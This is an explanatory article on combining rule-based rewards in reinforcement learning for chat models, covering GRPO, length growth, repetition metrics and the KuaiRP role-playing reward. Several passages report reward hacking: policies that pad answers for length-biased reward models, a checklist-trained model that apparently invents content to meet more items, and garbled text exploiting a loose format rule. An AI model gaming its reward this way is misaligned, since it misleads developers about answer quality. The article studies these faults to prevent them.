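# Rule-based composite rewards against length growth and repetition in chat models

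## How a chat model is trained with several rewards at once

A composite reward combines several simpler scores into one training score. Developers of chat models use composite rewards because a good answer has to be useful, keep to the expected format, stop at a sensible length and avoid repetition. Fixed rules can check some of these requirements, for instance with a character limit or a test for repeated phrases. Such rules are needed in particular because answers often get longer during training or over a conversation, and can become repetitive. The literature calls the increase in length length growth, length expansion or length inflation.

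### From imitation to reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, but that alone does not make it answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with questions about Germany and Italy. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example conversations and train the model to imitate the answers.

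Reinforcement learning usually comes after that, and it needs no example answers. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes its own answers, called *rollouts*. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. Because sampling is random, the same prompt produces different rollouts, and the algorithm uses the differences between them. A chat model normally receives one reward for the whole answer rather than one for each word. Many recipes also subtract a *KL penalty* when the policy drifts too far from the model it started as.

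### Where the score comes from

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, sort rewards into three groups: learned reward models, judge models and rules.

A *reward model* learns from preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the model to give that answer the higher score. The score can capture qualities that nobody can define exactly, such as tone. But it is only an estimate, and reinforcement learning tends to find answers for which the estimate is too high. Raising the score without improving the answer is called reward hacking. Because of this risk, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rules out learned reward models for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code. It uses two rules instead, one for a correct answer and one for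 the format.

A *judge model* is a language model that grades answers according to instructions in ordinary language. Developers can change what it grades by editing the instructions, without further training. But judge models have biases. Yang and colleagues list verbosity bias, a tendency to grade long answers higher, which is a problem if the aim is to keep answers short.

A *rule-based reward* is a score computed by a fixed program rather than a learned model. The *Reward Function* page in the documentation for swift, a training library, describes five ready-made ones: one for correctness, one for format, two for length and one for repetition. The repetition rule splits the answer into words and compares the number of different three-word runs with the total number of such runs. (A run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters is called an n-gram.) Rules like this take very little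 computation and always give the same answer the same score. However, they measure only what they are written to count, so a rule that only caps length would give "Yes." full marks as an answer to any question.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade answers against written rules, so a "rule-based" reward doesn't always come from a fixed program.

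### GRPO and the advantage

A reward of 0.6 means little on its own, since it might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, gets around this by sampling a group of rollouts for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

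The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. As Lambert explains, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. An answer with nine good sentences and one repeated sentence therefore becomes more or less likely as a whole, and training can distinguish the repeated sentence from the good ones only by comparing answers across many groups.

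Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a prompt, and a rule gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If two pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the six failures gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If seven pass and one fails, the failure gets about −2.65 and each pass only +0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the rarer outcome in the group. Lambert treats this as a bias toward prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but the policy then learns less from hard prompts where only a few rollouts succeed.

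If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy. Only the KL penalty still has an effect, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these silent groups. They are a particular problem for rules against occasional faults. If a policy breaks a length limit in one answer out of twenty and the rollouts are independent, all eight will pass in about 66% of groups (0.95 to the eighth power). Those groups provide no training signal about length, although the fault is still there. *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding such prompts and sampling others until the batch contains only mixed groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this for mathematics but notes that the discarded rollouts still use computing time.

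### Combining the sub-scores

GRPO needs one number per rollout, so a developer with several sub-scores has to merge them. Yang and colleagues find that developers mostly use a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each sub-score by a fixed weight and adds the results. For example, *OmniVChat* (2026), a paper on training models for audio-visual dialogue, adds a correctness score, 0.5 times a format rule, 0.5 times a style verdict from a judge model, and 0.1 times an efficiency score that compares correctness with length. The total runs from 0 to 2.1, so a reply can lose at most 0.1 for being inefficient.

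Sub-scores can also be combined in stricter ways. The *minimum* takes the lowest sub-score as the total. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) applies it to three pass-or-fail rules. The *product* multiplies the sub-scores together. *Gating* counts one sub-score only if another reaches a threshold, such as a brevity bonus given only to answers of decent quality.

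The table below compares the four on three invented answers. Both sub-scores run from 0 to 1, and shorter answers get higher length scores.

| | Good but long | Fair on both | Poor but short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Length score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum (half each) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Gated sum (half each; length counts only if quality is at least 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

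With a weighted sum, a high score on either reward can make up for a low score on the other, so both lopsided answers beat the balanced one. The minimum prevents this. The product only limits it. It favors the balanced answer here, but an answer with 1.0 for quality and 0.3 for length would score 0.30 and overtake it. If either score is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other score. With gating, high quality can still make up for excess length, but brevity can't make up for poor quality.

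A drawback of strictness is that, under the minimum, improving quality does not raise the total as long as length has the lower score. If every sub-score is pass or fail, the minimum and the product are identical, and the total does not show which rule the answer broke.

Summing rewards causes a separate problem with GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) considers two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first rollout fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both instead, the totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are the same in both cases because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The paper proposes computing an advantage for each reward separately, then adding them.

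One test of the method used mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29.8% right on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. Training with the method made its answers much shorter and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 29.4%. Training with ordinary GRPO lowered accuracy to 23.1%, and the model broke the length limit more often than with the new method.

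The same experiments are relevant to the choice between weighting the length reward and gating it. Staying short is much easier than solving a problem, and the small model learned it first. It reached the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Gating, which gives the length reward only to correct answers, worked better. Under ordinary GRPO, it raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Under the separate calculation, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. It is unclear how far this applies to chat, where most prompts have no single correct answer and the gate has to depend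 on a reward model or a judge.

### Three kinds of repetition

The word "repetition" covers three separate faults, and a rule against one can miss the others entirely.

*Repetition within an answer* is looping. For example, a user asks how to make tea, and the model replies, "Let the tea steep. Let the tea steep. Let the tea steep." The reply contains ten three-word sequences but only four distinct ones, so the rule in swift would easily catch the repetition.

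*Repetition across turns* is when a model copies from its earlier replies in the same conversation. For example, a user tells a model playing an innkeeper about a lost dog and, a few turns later, about a broken wagon. Both times the model replies, "Sit by the fire, traveler, and tell me your troubles." Neither reply contains any repetition within itself, so a rule has to compare the new reply with the earlier ones to detect the copying.

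*Repetition across answers* is the use of the same phrases for unrelated prompts. For example, a question about income tax and a question about onion soup might both get replies that open with "Great question! Let's break this down." Neither person has any reason to notice, and a rule that checks one conversation at a time can't detect it, so developers have to compare answers to many different prompts.

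### Penalties during generation

Developers can also counter repetition during generation, without any training. Before each new token, a language model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities. A decoding-time penalty changes those scores. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard versions. The repetition penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, however often, while the frequency penalty subtracts an amount that grows with each appearance.

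Frequency and repetition penalties both act on single tokens, including some that ordinary text has to repeat. With a frequency penalty of 0.3, a period that has appeared 40 times has 12 subtracted from its logit, which cuts its odds against an unused token by a factor of about 160,000. Ginart and colleagues found that in long outputs, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeats one token until the deduction becomes too large, then starts repeating another. A repetition penalty that is too strong also blocks spaces and periods. With the standard penalties, the rate of runaway repetition still reached 4% or more in their tests. Their own penalty, which targets longer repeated sequences within a sliding window, eliminated the loops, but they expect it to do worse when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times.

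Because a training reward acts on a finished answer, it can weigh repetition against quality, unlike a decoding penalty, which lowers token scores during generation. The reward changes the model itself, so it adds no computation when people later use the model. However, undoing a bad reward takes more training, while a user can switch off a bad decoding penalty. Ginart and colleagues observe that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, and they credit advances in training.

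## Why reinforcement learning makes answers longer and more repetitive

Training can remove repetitive loops from a chat model's answers, but it can also introduce them, and it often makes answers unnecessarily long. Reward models and judges tend to give long answers higher scores, and many other rewards ignore length. The formula that turns rewards into updates can penalize long answers less than short ones, and a checklist reward rises with every extra point an answer covers. Repetition stems from how language models predict text, even before reinforcement learning, which can make it worse.

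### Long answers get higher scores

Reward models learn a preference for length from human annotators. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that annotators find complex answers hard to check and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this pattern because length is much easier to detect than relevance or concision. During reinforcement learning, the policy can then get a higher score by restating points, adding formatting and inserting empty phrases.

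In an early study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement from training with a learned reward model, so the evaluation almost certainly favored long answers too.

A newer comparison suggests that length still matters but explains less of the improvement. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model several times, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Each run used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts. Some runs used mathematics problems and a rule that checked the final answer, while others used open-ended chat prompts, a reward model, or both. The trained models then answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4.

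| Prompts and reward | Median answer (tokens) | Answers reaching the 4,096-token limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 613 | 25.6% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, rule | 734 | 3.2% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 698 | 1.4% | 65.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 892 | 1.8% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 970 | 1.4% | 79.4% |

On mathematics prompts, training with the reward model led to slightly shorter answers than training with the rule. Answers became much longer only when the training prompts were open-ended. Average length does not show this growth. It fell from 1,444 tokens before training to 1,062 after training on chat, because a quarter of the base model's answers had reached the length limit and almost none did afterward.

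Arena-Hard also offers *style control*, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effects of length and formatting from the win rate. With this adjustment, the chat-trained model's win rate fell from 79.4% to 77.0%, and the win rate of the model trained on mathematics with a rule fell from 64.2% to 62.8%. The gap between them shrank from 15.2 points to 14.2, so length and formatting account for about one point of it.

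On a second test, AlpacaEval 2, length mattered more. Between the fifth and tenth pass through the chat prompts, the model's raw win rate rose from 46.5% to 58.4%, but its length-controlled rate rose only from 42.4% to 45.1%, so most of the apparent gain came from longer answers. By the fifteenth pass, the raw rate had reached 68.8% and the length-controlled rate 61.2%, so most of the later gain did not come from longer answers. This was a single run, and the timing could differ in another.

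### Length costs nothing when the reward ignores it

Answers can get longer during training even when the rule checks only the final answer and gives the same reward to 200 tokens of working as to 2,000. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Ring-Zero*, a report on training reasoning models with up to a trillion parameters. They followed simple questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt, and found that the answers kept getting longer as training went on. They call this *length inertia*.

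A further test, on a model with 104 billion parameters, compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per answer. With the higher limit, answers were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only marginally higher. The model had lengthened its answers generally instead of using the extra tokens only for difficult problems.

In the same project, one version of the format reward had a gap because it required only that the model put its reasoning between two tags. Answers grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and when Tang and colleagues read them, they found endless garbled text after the solution. A stricter version required a second pair of tags around the solution and an immediate stop after the last tag, and the garbled text disappeared.

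Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, measured the cost of such growth. At several points in training, they picked out the competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least 87.5% of 32 attempts. They then kept each set of problems fixed and tested the model on it throughout the rest of training. Accuracy on these easy problems stayed about the same, while the answers kept getting longer. Their measure compares the current average length with the shortest average that any checkpoint (a saved version of the model) reached at the required accuracy:

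length-scaling tax = (current length − shortest accurate length) ÷ shortest accurate length

In one long run, the shortest fully accurate checkpoint averaged 854 tokens on its set of easy problems, and the final model averaged about 1,016, or 19% more. In a separate set of experiments, the tax after 400 training steps was 40% to 45%, depending on the set of easy problems.

Silent groups explain part of this. Once the policy solves an easy problem in every rollout, the group provides no signal, so nothing keeps the answer at its earlier length. Hard problems still provide a signal, and because the same parameters produce every answer, an update that encourages longer work on a hard problem also changes the answers to easy ones. To test this explanation, Wan and colleagues trained a model only on hard problems, and the tax rose to between 50% and 58%. DAPO has a similar effect because it discards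 silent groups, which removes the easy problems from training.

The limit on answer length also mattered here, and a generous limit does most harm early in training. Doubling the limit from the start of training raised the tax at step 240 from 14–21% to 26–41%. When the researchers doubled it only after 300 steps, the tax at step 400 was slightly lower than with the old limit, and accuracy improved more.

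In chat, a reward model rarely gives every answer in a group the same score, so groups that provide no training signal should be less common than in mathematics. But the chat model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on a prompt that calls for a long essay can still affect its answer to a one-line question.

### How the loss formula can favor length

The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length in tokens, so that a long answer doesn't count for more than a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that this division introduces a bias.

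In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two passes, each right answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. The table shows the resulting push on each token for short and long answers, both right and wrong.

| Answer | Push per token, divided by length | Push per token, undivided |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0058 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.58 |
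| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0173 | +1.73 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.00173 | +1.73 |

The division gives each token of the long wrong answer a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one receives. Training therefore discourages short mistakes more strongly than long ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, the division favors short ones. Length is most likely to grow on hard prompts, where most rollouts are wrong.

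Several later methods, including Dr. GRPO (Liu, Chen and colleagues), drop the division by answer length. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses Dr. GRPO's formula to train models on fiction and health advice. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight whatever the length of its answer.

Yet Tang and colleagues observed the opposite of what this argument predicts. On their 104-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed flat with the division and grew without it. They used the formula without the division in the first stage of training to encourage long reasoning, then brought the division back in the second stage to stop the growth.

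Their explanation considers each answer's total contribution to the update rather than the contribution per token. Without dividing by length, a right answer of 1,000 tokens contributes 1,730 and one of 100 tokens contributes 173. Wrong answers also contribute more when they are long, with −580 for 1,000 tokens and −58 for 100. Whether answers get longer or shorter should therefore depend on whether long answers are right more often than short ones, as they often are on hard mathematics.

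The runs by Yin and colleagues also suggest that the undivided formula, which gives every token equal weight, doesn't lengthen answers by itself. Their median answer length on a standard mathematics test stayed between 433 and 557 tokens, compared with 466 before training. These runs are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones because the training was short and used a different algorithm. Dropping the division removes one bias toward length, but a developer who wants short answers still needs a reward that depends on length.

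### Checklists reward added content

For open-ended tasks, many developers have a judge model score answers against a checklist, called a rubric. The reward is often the share of items that the answer meets. If an answer meets five of eight items, its reward is 0.625, and adding a paragraph that meets a sixth raises the reward to 0.75. An irrelevant paragraph doesn't lower the reward unless an item asks for brevity, and a false statement may make the answer fail only one item.

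Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Learning to Learn from Context*, where they trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents. They first fine-tuned it on about 9,600 answers from a larger model and then trained it with a checklist reward. Their main test was CL-bench, which counts an answer as correct only if it meets every item on its checklist. The model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and the table gives the median length of each.

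| Training | Accuracy on CL-bench | Reasoning (tokens) | Answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22.80% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Then checklist reward | 24.60% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Then checklist reward, half of it all-or-nothing | 22.80% | 14,398 | 2,116 |
| Then checklist reward with a length penalty | 20.91% | 4,012 | 1,754 |

The plain checklist reward made answers 72% longer and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. It also raised the failure rate by about 2% on the items that require the model to avoid made-up information. Wu and colleagues suspect reward hacking, where the model writes more to meet more items and invents some of what it adds.

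Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. One gave half of the reward only if the answer met every item, which amounts to multiplying the pass-or-fail marks together. Answers became somewhat shorter than with the plain reward, but the reasoning grew even longer and the gain in accuracy disappeared. They suggest the all-or-nothing part gave the model too little feedback, since an answer that misses a single item gets nothing for meeting the rest.

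The second remedy lowered the reward once the reasoning passed 8,000 tokens, down to zero at 16,000. The reasoning became about half as long as it had been before reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell below that of fine-tuning alone, evidently because the model needed some of the lost reasoning. The answers were still longer than after fine-tuning, but the penalty applied to the reasoning, so we learn less about the answers from this experiment.

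### Why repetition feeds on itself

Language models can repeat the same text over and over even without reinforcement learning. In human writing, a phrase that has just appeared is often more likely than usual to appear again. Contracts repeat defined terms, songs have refrains, and lists start each line the same way. A model that has learned this pattern applies it to its own output, so each repeat makes the next one more likely. Researchers call this *self-reinforcement*.

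Repetition builds up quickly when each repeat makes the next more likely. In a hypothetical example, a model with a constant 10% chance of repeating its last sentence would do so four times in a row once in 10,000 tries. If the chance rose with each repeat, from 10% to 40%, 70% and 90%, this would happen about once in 40 tries.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that repetition in the training data lies behind this effect and several other proposed causes of looping. They measure repetition with a score that later work also uses:

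rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams)

For the looping reply about tea, rep-3 is 1 − (4 ÷ 10), or 0.6. To test their idea, Li and colleagues sorted texts by how repetitive they were, divided them into six parts and trained a small model on each. The models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, amplifying the repetition in their training data more than tenfold. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly hid repeated phrases from the model during training. This substantially reduced looping, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone.

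Fine-tuning can reduce or increase repetition, depending on the training data. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the two-word sequences in the output of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model were repeats. Fine-tuning on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition (5.5%) cut this to 15.1%, while a more repetitive set (10.3%) raised it to 54.1%. A chat model may therefore already tend to loop when reinforcement learning begins.

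Li and colleagues mostly had their models choose the most likely next token every time, which makes loops more common. Chat models usually sample with some randomness, which helps them break out of loops, but reinforcement learning can remove much of this protection. As Wang and colleagues note, making the tokens of a successful answer more likely makes the alternatives less likely, so the output becomes less varied. The usual measure of this variety is *entropy*, which is high when many continuations are plausible and low when the model nearly always picks the same one. At very low entropy, random sampling gives almost the same text as always choosing the most likely token.

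### Judges that overlook repeated phrasing

A reward could counteract the narrowing if it dropped whenever an answer became repetitive. Motwani and colleagues found evidence that a checklist judge may not provide such a reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a judge model that scored each story against a fixed checklist. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model leveled off early at around 55–65%.

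Entropy meanwhile fell to 73% of its starting value. The stories contained more repeated n-grams, and some had stray non-English tokens, but the judge kept giving high scores. This is easy to understand if the checklist has criteria such as a clear plot structure, because a story can have one and still use the same phrase in every paragraph.

To see how a single criterion becomes less useful during training, Motwani and colleagues trained separate models for 200 steps, each on one criterion. Scores on that criterion improved steadily, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Their own method has the judge compare stories in pairs and adds a new criterion every 100 steps, so that the target changes before the model can exploit it for long. With this method, entropy stayed at 93% of its starting value throughout training, and professional annotators preferred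 the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. When the researchers kept the pairwise comparisons but used all the criteria from the start, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps, so adding the criteria gradually was evidently a large part of what kept entropy high.

A rule that counts n-grams is a more direct safeguard, but its score is harder to interpret when answers are also getting longer. Wan and colleagues found that the longer answers to easy problems contained more words of hesitation and self-correction and a higher share of repeated two-word sequences, and they take both as signs of padding. However, any long text repeats common pairs such as "of the" more than a short one does, so the added length may explain part of the increase in repeated sequences.

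### When a longer answer is better

Some of the added length is useful, and a penalty that ignores this will make the model worse. Tang and colleagues tested the final version of their trillion-parameter model on two recent mathematics competitions, using its three settings for reasoning length.

| Setting | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
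| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Going from the low to the medium setting uses about 5,700 more tokens and adds around 22 points on each test. Going from medium to high uses another 12,700 tokens but adds only 0.6 points on the first test and 4.3 on the second. The same extra length can therefore help a lot on one problem and hardly at all on another, which an average over all problems doesn't show.

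Wan and colleagues use this in their proposed remedy. When the policy solves a problem in every rollout, they train it to imitate a slightly older version of itself, which preserves the shorter answers. They continue ordinary reinforcement learning on all other problems. The resulting model's answers to easy problems averaged 859 tokens, compared with 997 for a model that had only the ordinary training. Its answers to hard problems were longer, at 2,511 tokens compared with 2,329. Its overall accuracy was also higher, at 44.2% compared with 42.9%, so the extra text in the longer easy answers had no measurable benefit.

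Keeping answers to hard problems short, by contrast, reduced accuracy. In one comparison, the model imitated the version of itself from before reinforcement learning, and the set of problems treated as solved never changed. Answers to hard problems then averaged only 1,323 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 30.4%. Even a penalty that takes difficulty into account can shorten answers too much. On a set of web-search tasks, a length penalty that was stronger for easier questions removed nearly all of the excess length but lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 22.6%.

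These experiments can separate wasted length from useful length because mathematics problems and search questions have correct answers. If answers to the same questions get longer but no more accurate, researchers can count the extra tokens as waste. Everyday chat has no such check. The nearest equivalent is to compare win rates with and without an adjustment for length, and by that comparison most of the improvement that Yin and colleagues found in chat was real.

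However, if an answer is longer because it includes a warning or an example that the user needed, the adjustment may treat part of its advantage as a bias toward length. A more direct test would be to shorten the answers and ask users whether they miss anything, but none of these studies did that.

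## Three pass-or-fail rules for a role-playing model: KuaiRP

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained an early dialogue model with a reward that discouraged speakers from repeating themselves. Two copies of the model talked to each other, and the reward for each turn was a weighted sum of three scores: coherence (half the weight), how easy the turn was to answer (a quarter), and a penalty on similarity between a speaker's successive turns (a quarter). The penalty compared the vectors (lists of numbers) in which the model encoded the two turns, so it measured similarity in meaning. When human judges compared whole conversations, they preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the version from before this training in 12%. Some conversations still went in circles, with the speakers repeatedly asking for each other's name and age.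 Each speaker's successive turns were different, so the penalty did not prevent the loop.

Ten years later, the Chinese video company Kuaishou used a stricter test for repetition in KuaiRP, a series of models that play characters in games. The test compares a new reply with everything the character has said so far in the conversation. The reward combines this test with a limit on the reply's length in characters and a check of the markup, according to the company's September 2026 *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*. A reply that passes all three gets 1, and any other reply gets 0.

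### Faults that began in fine-tuning

Kuaishou's GameMind Lab wanted small models that could run on one consumer graphics card and play characters from the world of a particular novel. It started from two open models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, which have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. To create the fine-tuning data, the lab wrote profiles of 25 characters and had a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, play them. Another model played the users in ten styles based on real internet chat, sometimes with instructions to make typos or suddenly change the subject.

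At first, all of these conversations had 15 turns, and the fine-tuned model became much worse after about 10. Mixing conversations of 5 to 25 turns helped, but three faults still appeared in testing. The later the turn, the more likely the model was to write an overly long reply. It sometimes broke the markup that separates actions from speech, so the game couldn't display the actions properly. It also occasionally copied lines word for word from earlier in the conversation.

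KuaiRP had all three faults before reinforcement learning, which the lab then used to remove them. In *CPO* (2025), another paper on role-playing dialogue, reinforcement learning itself made replies longer. Their average length rose to the maximum within a few training steps unless the researchers added a penalty for long answers. *CPO* connects this risk to the length bias of judge models. KuaiRP's reward has no judge model, and it does not favor longer replies.

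The lab chose reinforcement learning because the faults were occasional and a program could detect most of them. It used GRPO, which needs groups with both passes and failures, and checking for several faults at once produces more of these groups. If a policy breaks one rule in 5% of its rollouts, about 66% of groups of eight contain no failures, as calculated earlier. With three such rules, broken independently, that share falls to about 29%.

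### How the reward works

The reward is the lowest of three sub-scores, each of which is either 0 or 1:

reward = min(format, length, diversity)

The *format* rule checks how the reply marks actions and how it uses colons. A single violation makes the score 0.

The *length* rule removes the text inside asterisks or parentheses, which mark actions, and passes the reply if 1 to 100 characters remain. In "(She lowers the lantern.) Wait here," only the last two words count. A hundred characters can hold several sentences of Chinese but only about 18 words of English, so a developer would have to change the limit for another language.

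The *diversity* rule tests for copying across turns:

1. The program splits the new reply and all of the character's earlier replies into sentences, at final punctuation marks, semicolons and line breaks.
2. It discards sentences of fewer than five characters.
3. It compares each remaining sentence in the new reply with each one in the earlier replies and keeps the highest similarity it finds.
4. The reply fails if that similarity is above 0.4. If there is nothing to compare, the reply passes.

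Similarity here means the Jaccard index, a standard measure of how much two sets overlap. The program removes the spaces, converts capitals to lowercase, and lists the distinct pairs of neighboring characters in each sentence, called character bigrams. It then calculates:

similarity = number of pairs found in both sentences ÷ number of pairs found in at least one of them

For example, "I will wait here" becomes "iwillwaithere", which has 12 distinct pairs, starting with "iw" and ending with "re". "I will wait there" has the same 12 pairs plus "tt". The similarity is therefore 12 ÷ 13, or 0.92, and the reply fails.

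The table shows how the rule would treat four possible new lines if the character had already said "I will wait here".

| New line | Shared pairs ÷ all pairs | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will wait there | 12 ÷ 13 | 0.92 | Fail |
| I will not wait here | 11 ÷ 16 | 0.69 | Fail |
| I will wait here until the rain stops and the road is dry | 12 ÷ 36 | 0.33 | Pass |
| I shall stay put | 1 ÷ 23 | 0.04 | Pass |

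A character who changes its mind fails, because the sentences with and without "not" look almost the same. "I shall stay put" passes, although it paraphrases the earlier line. The 2016 penalty compared meanings, so it might have caught this. An exact copy can also pass if it is part of a much longer sentence, as in the third row.

Two sentences with the same number of distinct character pairs can share up to 57% of them without exceeding the limit of 0.4. If each sentence has n pairs and they share k, their similarity is k ÷ (2n − k), which rises above 0.4 only when k is more than four-sevenths of n. Two Chinese sentences on different subjects would rarely come close, since written Chinese has thousands of characters and therefore far more possible pairs than English.

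The rule covers the whole conversation, so it would also have caught the loop in the 2016 dialogues. The repeated "What's your name?" would have scored 1.0 against its earlier use, no matter how many lines separated the two.

### Why the lowest score counts

The lab calls the minimum a "no-shortcut" mechanism, because a reply can't make up for breaking one rule by satisfying the others.

Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are too long, and one of them also copies an earlier line. If the reward is the average of the three scores, seven rollouts get 0.67 and the eighth gets 0.33. GRPO compares them only with one another, so the seven overlong replies each receive an advantage of +0.38 and become more likely, merely because the eighth was worse. If the reward is the minimum, all eight get 0 and the group has no effect on the policy.

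Under a pass-or-fail length rule, a reply of 101 characters gets the same 0 as one of 1,000, so the policy gets no credit for coming closer to the limit. A length score can instead fall gradually or depend on the other answers in the group. The lack of partial credit should matter little for a model that usually stays under the limit, because most groups will contain a few replies that pass. It would matter more for a model that nearly always writes too much.

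KuaiRP's reward also doesn't measure quality. A model that answered every message with "Mm." would get the full reward, because the reply isn't empty and contains no sentence long enough to compare. This is less likely because the policy starts as a fine-tuned model that already writes in character, and because the reward is the same for 20 characters as for 90, so a reply under the limit gains nothing by getting shorter. Quality could still decline while the reward stays the same, and only a separate evaluation would detect that.

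### Results on length and repetition

The lab evaluated its models with its own role-playing test, which it describes in *TRACE Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The test has 200 cases, each with a character profile and a checklist of requirements, 5,498 requirements in total. A language model plays the user and steers the conversation so that each requirement comes up. It marks a requirement as failed if the character violates it even once. Its verdicts matched the majority of seven human annotators on 93% of a sample of 600 requirements.

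The checklist provides two scores. *Character consistency* is the share of profile requirements that the model meets, and *memory* is the share of conversations in which it correctly recalls something the user said earlier. The other three scores apply to individual replies. A judge model checks language quality, and fixed rules check length and diversity. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model and stage | Length | Diversity | Language quality | Character consistency | Memory |
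|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 97.80 | 80.91 | 98.17 | 85.30 | 79.50 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 81.76 | 85.23 | 94.70 | 86.21 | 82.41 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 98.50 | 94.92 | 96.54 | 86.02 | 80.50 |
| 4B, original | 96.74 | 46.77 | 86.92 | 75.25 | 80.50 |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 68.58 | 85.17 | 90.02 | 80.07 | 73.23 |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 92.09 | 93.44 | 92.60 | 81.18 | 67.50 |

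In both models, reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the length score lost during fine-tuning and raised diversity by 8 to 10 points. Language quality also improved, although the 8B model remained slightly below its original score. Character consistency hardly changed.

Given the same prompts as the other models, the original models wrote far too much, so the lab added a length limit to their instructions. The original 8B model then scored 97.80 for length, almost as high as the trained model. The lab doesn't report trying the same instruction on the fine-tuned model, where it might have corrected much of the length problem without reinforcement learning. It is less likely to have stopped the repetition, since the original models had the lowest diversity scores.

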